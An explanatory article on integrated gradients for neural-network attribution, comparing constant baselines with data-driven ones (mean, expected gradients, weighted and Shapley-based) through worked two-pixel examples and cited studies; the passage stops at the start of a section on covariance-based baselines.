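# Data-driven baselines for integrated gradients, and whether they pass the sanity checks that constant baselines fail

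## What integrated gradients computes and what the baseline does in it

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph, a number called an attribution, which measures how much the feature contributed to the network's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and researchers have since applied it to retinal photographs, electrocardiograms, text and molecules.

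IG explains the difference between the network's prediction at the input and its prediction at a baseline, a second input that stands for the absence of whatever the network responds to. The baseline is also called the reference point or root point. It is usually a black image for image models and a vector of zeros for text models. These are constant baselines, which the user fixes once without looking at the data. IG with a black or zero baseline does badly on some of the sanity checks for attribution methods, and the constant baseline is a suspected cause. Several researchers have responded by computing the baseline from training data or by fitting it using both the data and the model. Whether these data-driven baselines fix the failures depends on what the baseline does in the IG formula.

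### From gradients to integrated gradients

Take the network as a function $F$ that maps $n$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to one score, such as the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat. If $F$ were linear, $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, feature $i$ would contribute $w_ix_i$, and people routinely use these products to interpret linear models. A deep network has no such fixed coefficients. Its closest equivalent is the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. An obvious first attempt at attribution is therefore to multiply the gradient at the input by the feature value.

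The gradient method can fail because of saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The function rises with slope 1 from $f(0)=0$ to $f(1)=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the method assigns zero attribution to the only feature, even though increasing that feature from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

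Large networks behave in much the same way. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, fades a photograph of a fireboat up from black and records the network's confidence at each step. Confidence largely levels off over the last 40 per cent of the fade, settling at a probability of about 0.4. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found an even earlier plateau in a different image classifier. The gradient at the finished photograph therefore mostly reflects small remaining changes in confidence, because the pixels that produced the prediction had their effect earlier in the fade.

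IG collects the gradients from the whole fade. With $x'$ for the baseline, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x-x')$ moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the integral is the average gradient along that line. The integral is multiplied by the difference factor, $x_i - x'_i$. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls these two parts "Cumulated Gradients" and "Delta", and notes that Delta gives more weight to features farther from the baseline.

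For the saturated function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the difference factor is 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2 and the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. This equals the full rise in the output, even though the gradient at the input is 0.

The difference factor is no arbitrary extra. Between baseline and input, feature $i$ travels a distance $x_i - x'_i$, and its contribution is slope times distance. Because of this factor the attributions obey an exact bookkeeping rule, completeness:

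$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, which follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus to the path between them. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation describes an option to skip multiplying the gradients by the input minus the baseline, but the attributions then generally no longer sum to that difference.

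Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so in practice a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Completeness provides a way to check whether $m$ is large enough: $m$ needs to be larger if the attributions don't add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. For the saturated function with $m=5$, the sum uses the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two lie on the slope, so the attribution is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$ instead of 1. With $m=21$, ten points lie on the slope and the attribution is 0.952.

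Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. TensorFlow's tutorial mentions step counts in the thousands. Captum uses 50 steps by default and can return the remaining gap, which it calls the "convergence delta". A small gap means that the sum approximates the integral well, but it isn't evidence that the baseline was sensible, because the rule holds for any baseline.

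### The axioms, and why they cannot choose a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted empirical tests of attribution methods. If someone alters the top-ranked pixels and the score drops, the ranking may be good, or the network may simply never have met such a mangled picture. They found no test that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from damage done to the data. So they argued from axioms instead, that is, from properties that any reasonable attribution ought to have:

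- *Sensitivity(a)*: if input and baseline differ in one feature only, and the predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their engineers built them.
- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the prediction at the input minus the prediction at the baseline.
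- *Sensitivity(b)*, or *dummy*: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- *Symmetry preservation*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

IG has all six properties. Plain gradients lack the first, as the saturated function showed. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack the second. They propagate the score back through the network layer by layer, using their own rules.

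IG is also one member of a family. Nothing forces the route from baseline to input to be straight. For any curve $\gamma$ with $\gamma(0)=x'$ and $\gamma(1)=x$, one can integrate the gradients along it,

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha ,$$

and the result is a path method. The 2017 paper claimed that path methods are the only methods with implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, and that among single paths only the straight line preserves symmetry.

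The first of these claims is false as it stands. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) traces it to a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint project, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's score can go down as well as up, so the theorem does not apply. Integrating along a path that doubles back on itself, for example, satisfies the four axioms but falls outside the family that the theorem describes. The paper repairs the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions if the score never falls while the features move from their baseline values towards their input values. With this axiom, and for smooth enough functions, the methods that remain are exactly the averages over paths that never double back.

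These axioms constrain the path but take the baseline as given, so defending a particular baseline requires reasons from outside the axioms. Completeness holds "for any baseline", as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, and so do the other five axioms. For the saturated function at input 2, the feature gets an attribution of 1 with baseline 0, but an attribution of 0 with baseline 1, where the output is already 1. Both attributions satisfy every axiom, but only the first implies that the feature mattered. The axioms also don't favour constant baselines over data-driven ones. Lundstrom and colleagues show that matching versions of the axioms hold when an average over a distribution of baselines, such as the training examples, replaces the single baseline.

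### The original advice on baselines

The 2017 paper does offer such reasons, starting from how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the case where the cause is absent, and the paper sets two requirements for it.

The baseline should have a score near zero. If $F(x') \approx 0$, completeness gives $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx F(x)$, so a user can read the attributions as shares of the prediction itself and ignore the baseline. But an image that contains signal can also score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed perturbation that pushes its "elephant" score to zero. With this picture as the baseline for an elephant image, the attributions would partly describe the perturbation and the microscope. The baseline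 should therefore also convey no signal, so that whatever appears in the attributions comes from the input.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it scores near zero and contains no objects. The paper notes that an image of pure noise also contains no objects, but favors black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, it recommends the all-zero embedding vector, where an embedding is the list of numbers a language network uses to represent a word. No real word has that vector, but the paper argues that training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words toward zero. For molecules, it sets the features that describe atoms and pairs of atoms to zero.

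*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives another reason why zero inputs tend to score near zero. If a network has no additive constants in its layers and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin, a zero input produces exactly zero for every class. Real networks have such constants, but their output for a zero input is often still close to zero. The paper calls the zero baseline "reasonable, although arbitrary".

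The original paper advises choosing a baseline with a score near zero, but it also describes the baseline as an input at which the prediction is neutral. For a classifier with a thousand categories, these are almost the same thing, because a network with no information about the input should give each category a very low score. They differ for a model that estimates the risk of a disease. A score near zero there is a confident prediction of "healthy", while a neutral prediction would be closer to the share of patients who have the disease.

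In practice, people still use zero baselines but mostly no longer give reasons for them. Captum defaults to a baseline of zeros. What those zeros depict depends on how the data was prepared. If the user subtracts the average colour of the training images from each input, an all-zero input represents a uniform image in that average colour, and black is represented by other values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the baseline among five choices that determine what an attribution means, and ask researchers to report it.

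### A dark pixel that gets nothing

Consider a picture with two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a model that responds to a bright pixel next to a dark one:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2).$$

The input is $(1, 0)$, with the first pixel white and the second black. This is the pattern the model detects, so $f(1,0)=1$. The baseline is the black image $(0,0)$, which satisfies the near-zero requirement because $f(0,0)=0$.

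The straight line from baseline to input consists of the points $(\alpha, 0)$. The two gradients are $\partial f/\partial x_1 = 1 - x_2$ and $\partial f/\partial x_2 = -x_1$, which on this line equal 1 and $-\alpha$. Their averages are 1 and $-1/2$. The difference factors are $1-0=1$ and $0-0=0$. So

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1 \times 1 = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 0 \times \left(-\tfrac12\right) = 0 .$$

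The attributions are $(1, 0)$. They add up to $f(1,0)-f(0,0)=1$, so completeness holds. But the model also depends on the second pixel, since turning it white lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient with respect to that pixel averages $-1/2$ along the path, and the pixel's attribution is zero only because the difference factor is zero.

This attribution violates none of the axioms. The input and baseline differ only in the first pixel, so sensitivity(a) requires credit only for that pixel. Sensitivity(b) requires a zero for every feature the model ignores, but it also allows zeros for features the model uses.

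Whenever $x_i = x'_i$, the attribution of feature $i$ is zero, for every network and every setting of its weights. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the method's inventors, write in *A Note about* that such features "are guaranteed to receive zero attribution". At equal average gradients, a feature's attribution is proportional to its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is the pixel's brightness, so a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets nine times the attribution of a pixel of brightness 0.1.

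In Sturmfels and colleagues' examples, IG with a black baseline leaves the black parts of a killer whale unmarked in a photograph. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, found that IG maps for other networks also mostly failed to highlight dark objects. A baseline of another colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour, so a white baseline leaves white pixels unmarked.

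This would cause problems in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for pictures of skin lesions, because a dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma and the difference factor would leave the lesion with almost no attribution. The paper argues this from the formula, and its comparison shows two kinds of noise baseline but no black one. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that uses a table of health records and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. The model reports a high risk for a patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, but IG with the all-zero baseline gives blood sugar an attribution of exactly 0.

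### The defence of the zero, and the question it leaves

The zero is arguably correct. Sturmfels and colleagues report that the original authors acknowledged it, and call it central to what a baseline is, because the baseline marks features as missing and missing features should not get credit. The two-pixel example partly supports this. Only the first pixel changed between $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so all of the change in the output is due to that pixel. The attribution $(1,0)$ is therefore the right answer to the question "what made this picture score higher than a black one?"

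This defence requires "black" to mean "missing", which it doesn't for most networks. A network has no separate symbol for a missing pixel, so the baseline has to be made of ordinary input values. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* describes this as ambiguous, because a feature may have the baseline value either to represent nothing or because that happens to be its value. In the two-pixel picture, the black second pixel is half of the pattern, so the black baseline gives a wrong answer about which pixels the prediction depends on, which is what most people want to learn from a heat map.

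People who accept all of this still disagree about where the fault lies. Goh and colleagues suspect the method itself. Black images and random noise are both statistical outliers for most trained networks, and there may be no fixed baseline that suits every input and stays close to real data. If there isn't, IG's need for one would be a design flaw. When IG failed a check on randomised networks, Sundararajan and Taly blamed both the way the check handled signs and the zeros that the baseline forced.

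The choice of baseline can greatly change how well IG scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran ordinary IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with one network, changing only the baseline. It reported DiffID, a score that combines inserting and deleting the top-ranked pixels and on which higher is better. IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an image in the mean colour, and 0.304, nearly double the first score, with a blurred copy of the input. The paper's own variant, which keeps the all-zero baseline but replaces the straight path, scored 0.345. These results support changing either the baseline or the path, though they come from one table and one network.

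When IG fails a check, the method or the baseline may be at fault. The cleanest way to find out which is to keep the method, replace the constant baseline with one estimated from data, and run the same check again.

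## Baselines taken from the training data: the mean and the average over examples

The simplest data-driven baselines use an average. One can average the inputs and use the result as the baseline for IG, or run IG from many training examples and average the attributions. For a linear model $F(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$, both procedures give feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, where $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average over the data. Neural networks are not linear, so the two procedures can give a feature different attributions, and the sum of the attributions can also differ.

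### One typical input

The mean baseline sets each feature to its average over the $N$ training examples, $\bar x_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N x_i^{(j)}$. Computing it takes one pass through the data, and IG then runs as before, along a single line. For photographs, one can average each pixel position separately (the mean image) or average over positions as well (the mean colour). *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried both on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. The scenes have a grey background, so both averages came out grey. A baseline estimated from data can therefore be very close to a constant colour.

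For the two-pixel model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-x_2)$, suppose the training data consist of just two pictures, an all-black one $(0,0)$ and an all-white one $(1,1)$. The mean picture is $(0.5, 0.5)$. On the line from there to the input $(1,0)$, the first pixel rises from 0.5 to 1 and the second falls from 0.5 to 0. The gradient $1-x_2$ averages 0.75 and the gradient $-x_1$ averages $-0.75$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 0.5\times 0.75 = 0.375,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (-0.5)\times(-0.75) = 0.375 .$$

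The dark pixel got zero attribution with the black baseline and now gets as much as the white one. But a pixel that matches the new baseline now gets zero instead. The second pixel in the input $(1, 0.5)$ is an example, although turning it white would lower the output from 0.5 to 0.

The median baseline uses each feature's median over the training data instead of its mean, so a few extreme examples have little effect on it. When one value dominates a feature, the median equals that value. If nine of every ten training pictures are black, the median picture is also black, and a black pixel in the input again gets zero attribution.

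Another problem, specific to the mean, is that it may be an input that never occurs. Here the mean is a grey picture, and no training picture is grey. The model outputs 0 for both pictures in the data but 0.25 for their mean, so the attributions add up to $1-0.25=0.75$. They compare the input with an artificial picture that already produces a quarter of the model's full response.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, raise this objection for weather and climate models. They trained a small network to forecast the state of Lorenz-63, a system of three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly-shaped curve without ever settling down, a short time ahead. They warn that the mean of a system's states may be a state the system never reaches, which can be a problem for a network trained only on realistic states, and that the straight line between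 two physical states can still cross states without physical meaning. They don't measure these effects, but their maps do show the blind spot. Plain gradients are largest near the centre of the butterfly, where small changes decide which wing the system visits next, but IG with the mean state as baseline gives all three variables little importance there.

Higgs and colleagues partly defend the low attribution that a mean baseline gives to variables near their average, because those variables can explain little of a prediction's difference from the average prediction. The mean of normalised data is zero, so some papers that report a "zero baseline" used a mean baseline.

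### Expected gradients

In expected gradients (EG), every baseline is a real example. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define the attribution of a feature as its IG attribution averaged over baselines $x'$ from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\int \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\,p_D(x')\,dx'=\mathop{\mathbb E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

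The second form is the useful one in practice. IG's integral along the line is itself an average over $\alpha$, so a single random draw can pick the baseline and the point on the line together, and nobody has to finish the integral for any one baseline. The algorithm is short:

1. Draw a training example $x'$.
2. Draw a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and form the mixed input $x'+\alpha(x-x')$.
3. Compute the gradient of the score at the mixed input.
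4. Multiply each feature's gradient by $x_i-x'_i$.
5. Repeat this $k$ times and average the results.

For the two-pixel input $(1,0)$, suppose the first draw is the black picture with $\alpha=0.2$. The mixed input is $(0.2,0)$, the gradients there are $(1,-0.2)$, and the differences between the input and the picture are $(1,0)$, so the draw contributes $(1,0)$. If the second draw is the white picture with $\alpha=0.6$, the mixed input is $(1,0.4)$, the gradients are $(0.6,-1)$, and the differences are $(0,-1)$, so the draw contributes $(0,1)$. The average is $(0.5,0.5)$, which is also the exact EG attribution. In each draw, only the pixel that differs from the drawn picture receives attribution.

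The Captum library offers nearly the same estimator under the name GradientSHAP, with an option to add random noise to the input before each draw.

EG has its own version of completeness. Averaging IG's rule over the baselines gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{EG}_i(x)=F(x)-\mathop{\mathbb E}_{x'\sim D}\big[F(x')\big].$$

The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Erion and colleagues write loosely that they sum to the output, which is true only when the average prediction is zero. In the two-pixel example, the average prediction is 0 and the attributions total 1. The mean baseline gave a total of 0.75 because the model's output for the average picture differs from its average output.

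This suits the disease-risk model from the previous section. EG divides the difference between one patient's risk and the average risk of the reference patients among the features, without needing a single patient for whom the model is neutral. The patient's blood sugar of 0 can also receive attribution now, because nearly all reference patients have some other value, so the difference factor is no longer zero.

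EG can still give a feature zero attribution. For the model $F(x)=x$ with input 0.5, a baseline of 0 gives $+0.5$ and a baseline of 1 gives $-0.5$, so EG averages them to zero. In a linear model, a feature at its average value always gets zero attribution, just as with the mean baseline. How far EG reduces the blind spot of a single baseline depends on the model.

Erion and colleagues designed the method for use during training. They add a penalty to the training objective that pushes attributions towards a desired pattern, such as similar values for neighbouring pixels. Plain IG is slow for this because it needs dozens to hundreds of gradients per example, and they cite earlier work in which it made training take up to thirty times as long. EG needs only one draw per example, because the errors average out over many training steps, and every training example serves as a baseline over one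 pass through the data. They also compared EG with IG on 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data, and EG did better on 17. Most margins were small (3.731 against 3.667 on the first score), and their significance test assumes the 18 scores are independent, although all come from the same synthetic benchmark.

### How many draws an explanation needs

One draw per example is enough in training but too few to explain a single prediction. In the two-pixel example, every draw of the black picture contributes $(1,0)$ and every draw of the white one contributes $(0,1)$, whatever $\alpha$ is. After $k$ draws, the estimate is the share of black draws for the first pixel and the share of white draws for the second. Each share has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.16 after ten draws and 0.05 after a hundred, while the correct value is 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.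 With IG from one baseline, the error falls faster because the points are evenly spaced. For the saturated function in the previous section, going from 5 to 21 steps cut the error from 0.2 to 0.048.

The completeness gap, which shows when IG needs more steps, is also a weaker check here. In the two-pixel example, the attributions from each draw sum to exactly 1, the correct total, so the gap is zero after a single draw even though the attributions are still $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. It is safer to repeat the calculation with fresh draws and see whether the attributions change.

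### Which examples to compare with

Averaging over a distribution replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this has "simply postponed the problem". The two-pixel example suggests that to some extent it has. Here are the attributions for the input $(1,0)$ with two different mixes of the same two training pictures:

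| Baseline | Half black, half white | Nine black to one white |
|---|---|---|
| Black picture | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Median picture | (0.375, 0.375) | (1, 0) |
| Mean picture | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.855, 0.055) |
| Expected gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) |

The model is the same in both columns and depends on the dark pixel just as much in each. But when nearly every reference picture is dark, a dark pixel barely distinguishes this picture from the others, so its share of the attribution shrinks. EG correctly reflects what distinguishes the input from the data, but someone who wants to know which pixels the model uses could easily misread the 0.1.

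Higgs and colleagues describe a climate experiment that shows how much the baseline can change an explanation. In it, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With an all-zero map as the baseline, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C, and they cover much of the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850 to 1880, they explain what made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they fall mainly on land and midlatitude oceans. With 2025 as the baseline, the attributions are small because they explain a difference of only 0.3°C. All three baselines are defensible, and the choice between them depends on which question the user wants to answer.

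Physicists looking for a new particle want to know what separates rare "signal" events from the common "background" events that known processes produce, so background events are a natural reference set. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, trained a network to tell the two apart in about a million simulated collisions. They reject the all-zero baseline because some of the measured quantities can't be zero, an angle of zero is a specific direction and not a missing one, and no physical event is all zeros. A single background event is also a poor baseline, because any feature that happens to have the same value in that event and in the signal gets little credit. So they ran IG from about 200 background events, 20 from each of ten processes, and averaged the attributions. This is EG with the background class as the reference set,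 although the paper calls it an "averaged baseline". A second version weights each process by how often it occurs in reality.

To compare the baselines, Bardhan and colleagues ranked the features by attribution, retrained the network on only the top $k$, and recorded its accuracy. Both averaged baselines gave higher accuracy than the zero baseline until $k$ reached about 15, when the lists contained most of the useful features. The weighted average did slightly better than the unweighted one. It also gave a more sensible rank to the masses of the reconstructed particle jets, which barely separate signal from background. These ranked in the top five with the zero baseline and the unweighted average, but much lower with realistic weights. This is decent evidence that both the reference set and its proportions matter. However, retraining measures whether a feature is useful for the task, and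 the original network may have relied on different features. An ablation test on the original network showed no clear pattern, which Bardhan and colleagues explained by overlap between features.

In medicine, the natural reference is often a healthy or resting state. Cardiologists read an electrocardiogram (ECG) by comparing it with a normal one, and no living heart produces a flat line at zero. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) therefore uses a recording of a sitting person as the baseline. The network it explains recognises seven activities, from sitting to running, with 98.5 per cent accuracy. Because the baseline is a single real recording, it avoids the problem of averaging, which creates a heartbeat that no heart produced.

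The resting recording needs to be carefully aligned with the target. Suppose a heartbeat is a single spike and the target is $(0,0,1,0)$. A resting recording that starts one sample later in the cycle reads $(0,1,0,0)$, so the difference factor is $(0,-1,1,0)$ even though the heartbeats are identical. Getnet and colleagues shift the resting recording by up to one heartbeat and keep the position where its inner product with the target has the largest absolute value. "Shift-invariant" in their title refers to this alignment in time.

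In recordings from 54 people, the highest attributions fell around the P and T waves, the two low bumps before and after the heartbeat's main spike. The spike itself, the QRS complex, scored low for almost every activity. The paper explains that exertion changes the P and T waves much more than the spike. That is plausible, but the alignment method probably contributes too. Aligning by the largest inner product tends to line up the tallest spikes, which makes the difference factor small there. The paper shows no comparison with a zero baseline that could separate the two explanations.

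In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) compared two baselines for a network that distinguishes 70 patients with depression from 70 healthy people using electroencephalograms (EEG), recordings of electrical activity at 19 points on the scalp. One baseline was all zeros, and the other was Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. They report that the ranking of the scalp positions stayed reasonably stable. However, the two baselines are more similar than they sound, because Šarčević and Frid had already subtracted each channel's training mean from the inputs. The all-zero baseline is therefore the mean baseline, and the noise varies randomly around it. (In their results section, they describe the second baseline as specific to each subject, so it isn't clear which pair they compared.) They also averaged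 the absolute attributions over time, people and repeated runs before ranking, which could hide large changes in individual explanations.

There is weak evidence in the same study that real examples might matter more. Šarčević and Frid also ran DeepSHAP, a related attribution method, with 40 random training segments as its reference set. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, DeepSHAP's agreement with the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44, while agreement between IG and another gradient method was 0.93. But DeepSHAP also uses a different formula, so either the formula or the baselines could explain the difference.

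### Noise centred on the input

A distribution of baselines need not come from data at all. One option is to add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to the input itself, so that $x'=x+\varepsilon$. Then $x-x'=-\varepsilon$, the mixed input is $x+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, and the EG formula becomes

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb E\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F\big(x+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

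(*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* prints this without the minus sign that completeness requires.) The result closely resembles SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad takes the gradient at the noisy copy, where $\alpha=0$, while EG takes it at a random point between the noisy copy and the input. SmoothGrad also either leaves the gradient unchanged or multiplies it by the noisy input, while EG multiplies it by the noise alone.

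For the two-pixel input $(1,0)$, SmoothGrad averages to the ordinary gradients, $(1,-1)$, while EG averages to $(0,0)$ for any amount of noise because positive and negative noise cancel. Completeness also gives a total of zero, because the average output over the noisy copies equals the output at the input. For small noise in general, the attribution is about $-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial^2F/\partial x_i^2$, which measures the score's curvature, not how the score reached its value. Sturmfels and colleagues cut the noise off at the limits of valid pixel values, which breaks the exact cancellation, but a baseline distribution centred on the input still represents a missing input poorly.

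### Giving some baselines more weight

EG weights all training examples equally. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that some examples are poor baselines for a given input, for instance because they share its key features and so cancel the difference factor. Their method runs IG from each baseline separately, ranks the features, and counts the number $D$ of top-ranked features that must be blanked out to halve the model's score. Each baseline gets a weight $w$ proportional to $1/D$, so baselines that rank the important features higher count for more. The weighted attributions add up to $F(x)-\sum_k w_kF(x'_k)$.

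On images, with five to ten baselines per input, the method lowered the deletion score on all six networks tested. This score is the network's average confidence as one blanks out the top-ranked pixels, and lower is better. The reductions ranged from 24 to 35 per cent, and for ResNet50 the score fell from 0.045 to 0.029. The weights already favour baselines that do well at deleting pixels, which makes these reductions less impressive. The overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the outline of the object is a fairer measure, because the weighting does not use the outline. This overlap rose by 10 to 17 per cent, from 0.390 to 0.447 for ResNet50. It is also an imperfect measure, since a network may use pixels outside the object.

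The weighting can bring back the constant colour that EG removed from the baseline, because the test that sets the weights uses a constant colour to blank out pixels. Suppose that colour is black in the two-pixel example. The black baseline ranks the white pixel first, and blanking it takes the score from 1 to 0, so $D=1$. The white baseline ranks the dark pixel first. Blanking that pixel does nothing because it is already black, so both pixels must be blanked, and $D=2$. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the attributions move from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.667,0.333)$.

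The theoretical claims also have gaps. Tran and colleagues prove that their estimate varies less than EG's, but they assume that better-scoring baselines vary less and that both methods estimate the same true attribution. The second assumption fails in the two-pixel example, where the methods converge to different numbers. They also claim that a feature the model uses never gets zero attribution, but positive and negative attributions can cancel. For $F(x)=x$ at 0.5 with baselines 0 and 1, both baselines have $D=1$ and the weighted attribution is zero. Finally, they suggest saving 40 to 50 per cent of the computation by dropping the worst baselines, but identifying those requires running IG from all of them first.

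Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, build a set of baselines from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each player's share is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over all the groups the player could join. Applying this rule to a network means switching features on one at a time in every possible order, whereas IG follows a single straight path from baseline to input. An exact calculation for $n$ features involves $2^n$ groups, far too many for an image.

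Shapley Integrated Gradients copies a random group of patches from the input into a default image and uses the mixture as an IG baseline. It repeats this for many groups and averages the results. The Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, so with four patches, groups of 0, 1, 2 and 3 patches should each make up a quarter of the baselines. But the algorithm as printed draws each size in proportion to the weight of a single group, so it picks sizes 0 and 3 three times as often as sizes 1 and 2.

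In GridWorld, a toy maze small enough to compute exact Shapley values, Liu and colleagues' baseline came closer to the true ranking of the 12 or 20 players than zero, mean or random baselines did, and varied less between runs. On 500 ImageNet photographs, however, removing the pixels it ranked highest had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest with the zero or mean baseline. The claimed improvement on images is based on the appearance of the heat maps, which seem to follow birds and faces more closely.

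Mixing the input with a black default image can't replace a data-driven baseline, because it fails on black input pixels. At each position, a mixture contains either the black default pixel or a copy of the input pixel. Where the input pixel is black, these are the same, so the difference factor is zero in every baseline, and averaging over more baselines doesn't change that. To avoid this, the default image would itself have to come from the data.

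### Activations inside a network

IG also works on the activations inside a network, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, but there is no black image to use as a default baseline there. The obvious substitute is the all-zero vector, but its meaning depends on how the network encodes its input.

Suppose the same model as before has a first layer that turns the two pixels into $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=1-x_2$, and the rest of the network multiplies them, so $f=h_1h_2$. The input $(1,0)$ produces the activations $(1,1)$, and IG from all-zero activations gives $(0.5,0.5)$, whereas IG from a black picture gave $(1,0)$. The results differ because zero activations correspond to a picture with a black first pixel and a white second pixel, not to a black picture, and nobody would pick that picture as a default.

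The data-driven estimators need no such default, because one can run the training examples through the network, record the activations, and either average them or sample from them. The black training picture produces $(0,1)$ and the white one produces $(1,0)$, so the mean is $(0.5,0.5)$. The mean baseline gives $(0.375,0.375)$ and EG gives $(0.5,0.5)$, the same values as at the pixels. The objection to the mean also applies here, since the mean has both units half on, while each training picture turns on exactly one.

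## Baselines that remove only the signal: estimating a reference point from covariance

The mean baseline and EG compare every input with the same reference, but some models call for a baseline that changes with the input. Suppose one microphone picks up a voice $y$ and a hum $e$, while a second microphone, farther away, picks up only the hum:

$$x_1 = y + e,\qquad x_2 = e .$$

A model can recover the voice by subtracting one reading from the other, $F(x)=x_1-x_2=y$, which makes it linear with weights $w=(1,-1)$. With a voice of 2 and a hum of 5, the input is $(7,5)$ and the output is 2. IG with an all-zero baseline gives the attributions $(7,-5)$. They add up to 2, as completeness requires, but the hum contributes 5 to the first and $-5$ to the second even though it has no effect on the output. A baseline that keeps the hum and removes only the voice would give the attributions $(2,0)$.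 *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) shows how to estimate such a baseline from the covariance between inputs and outputs.

### Why the weights don't point at the signal

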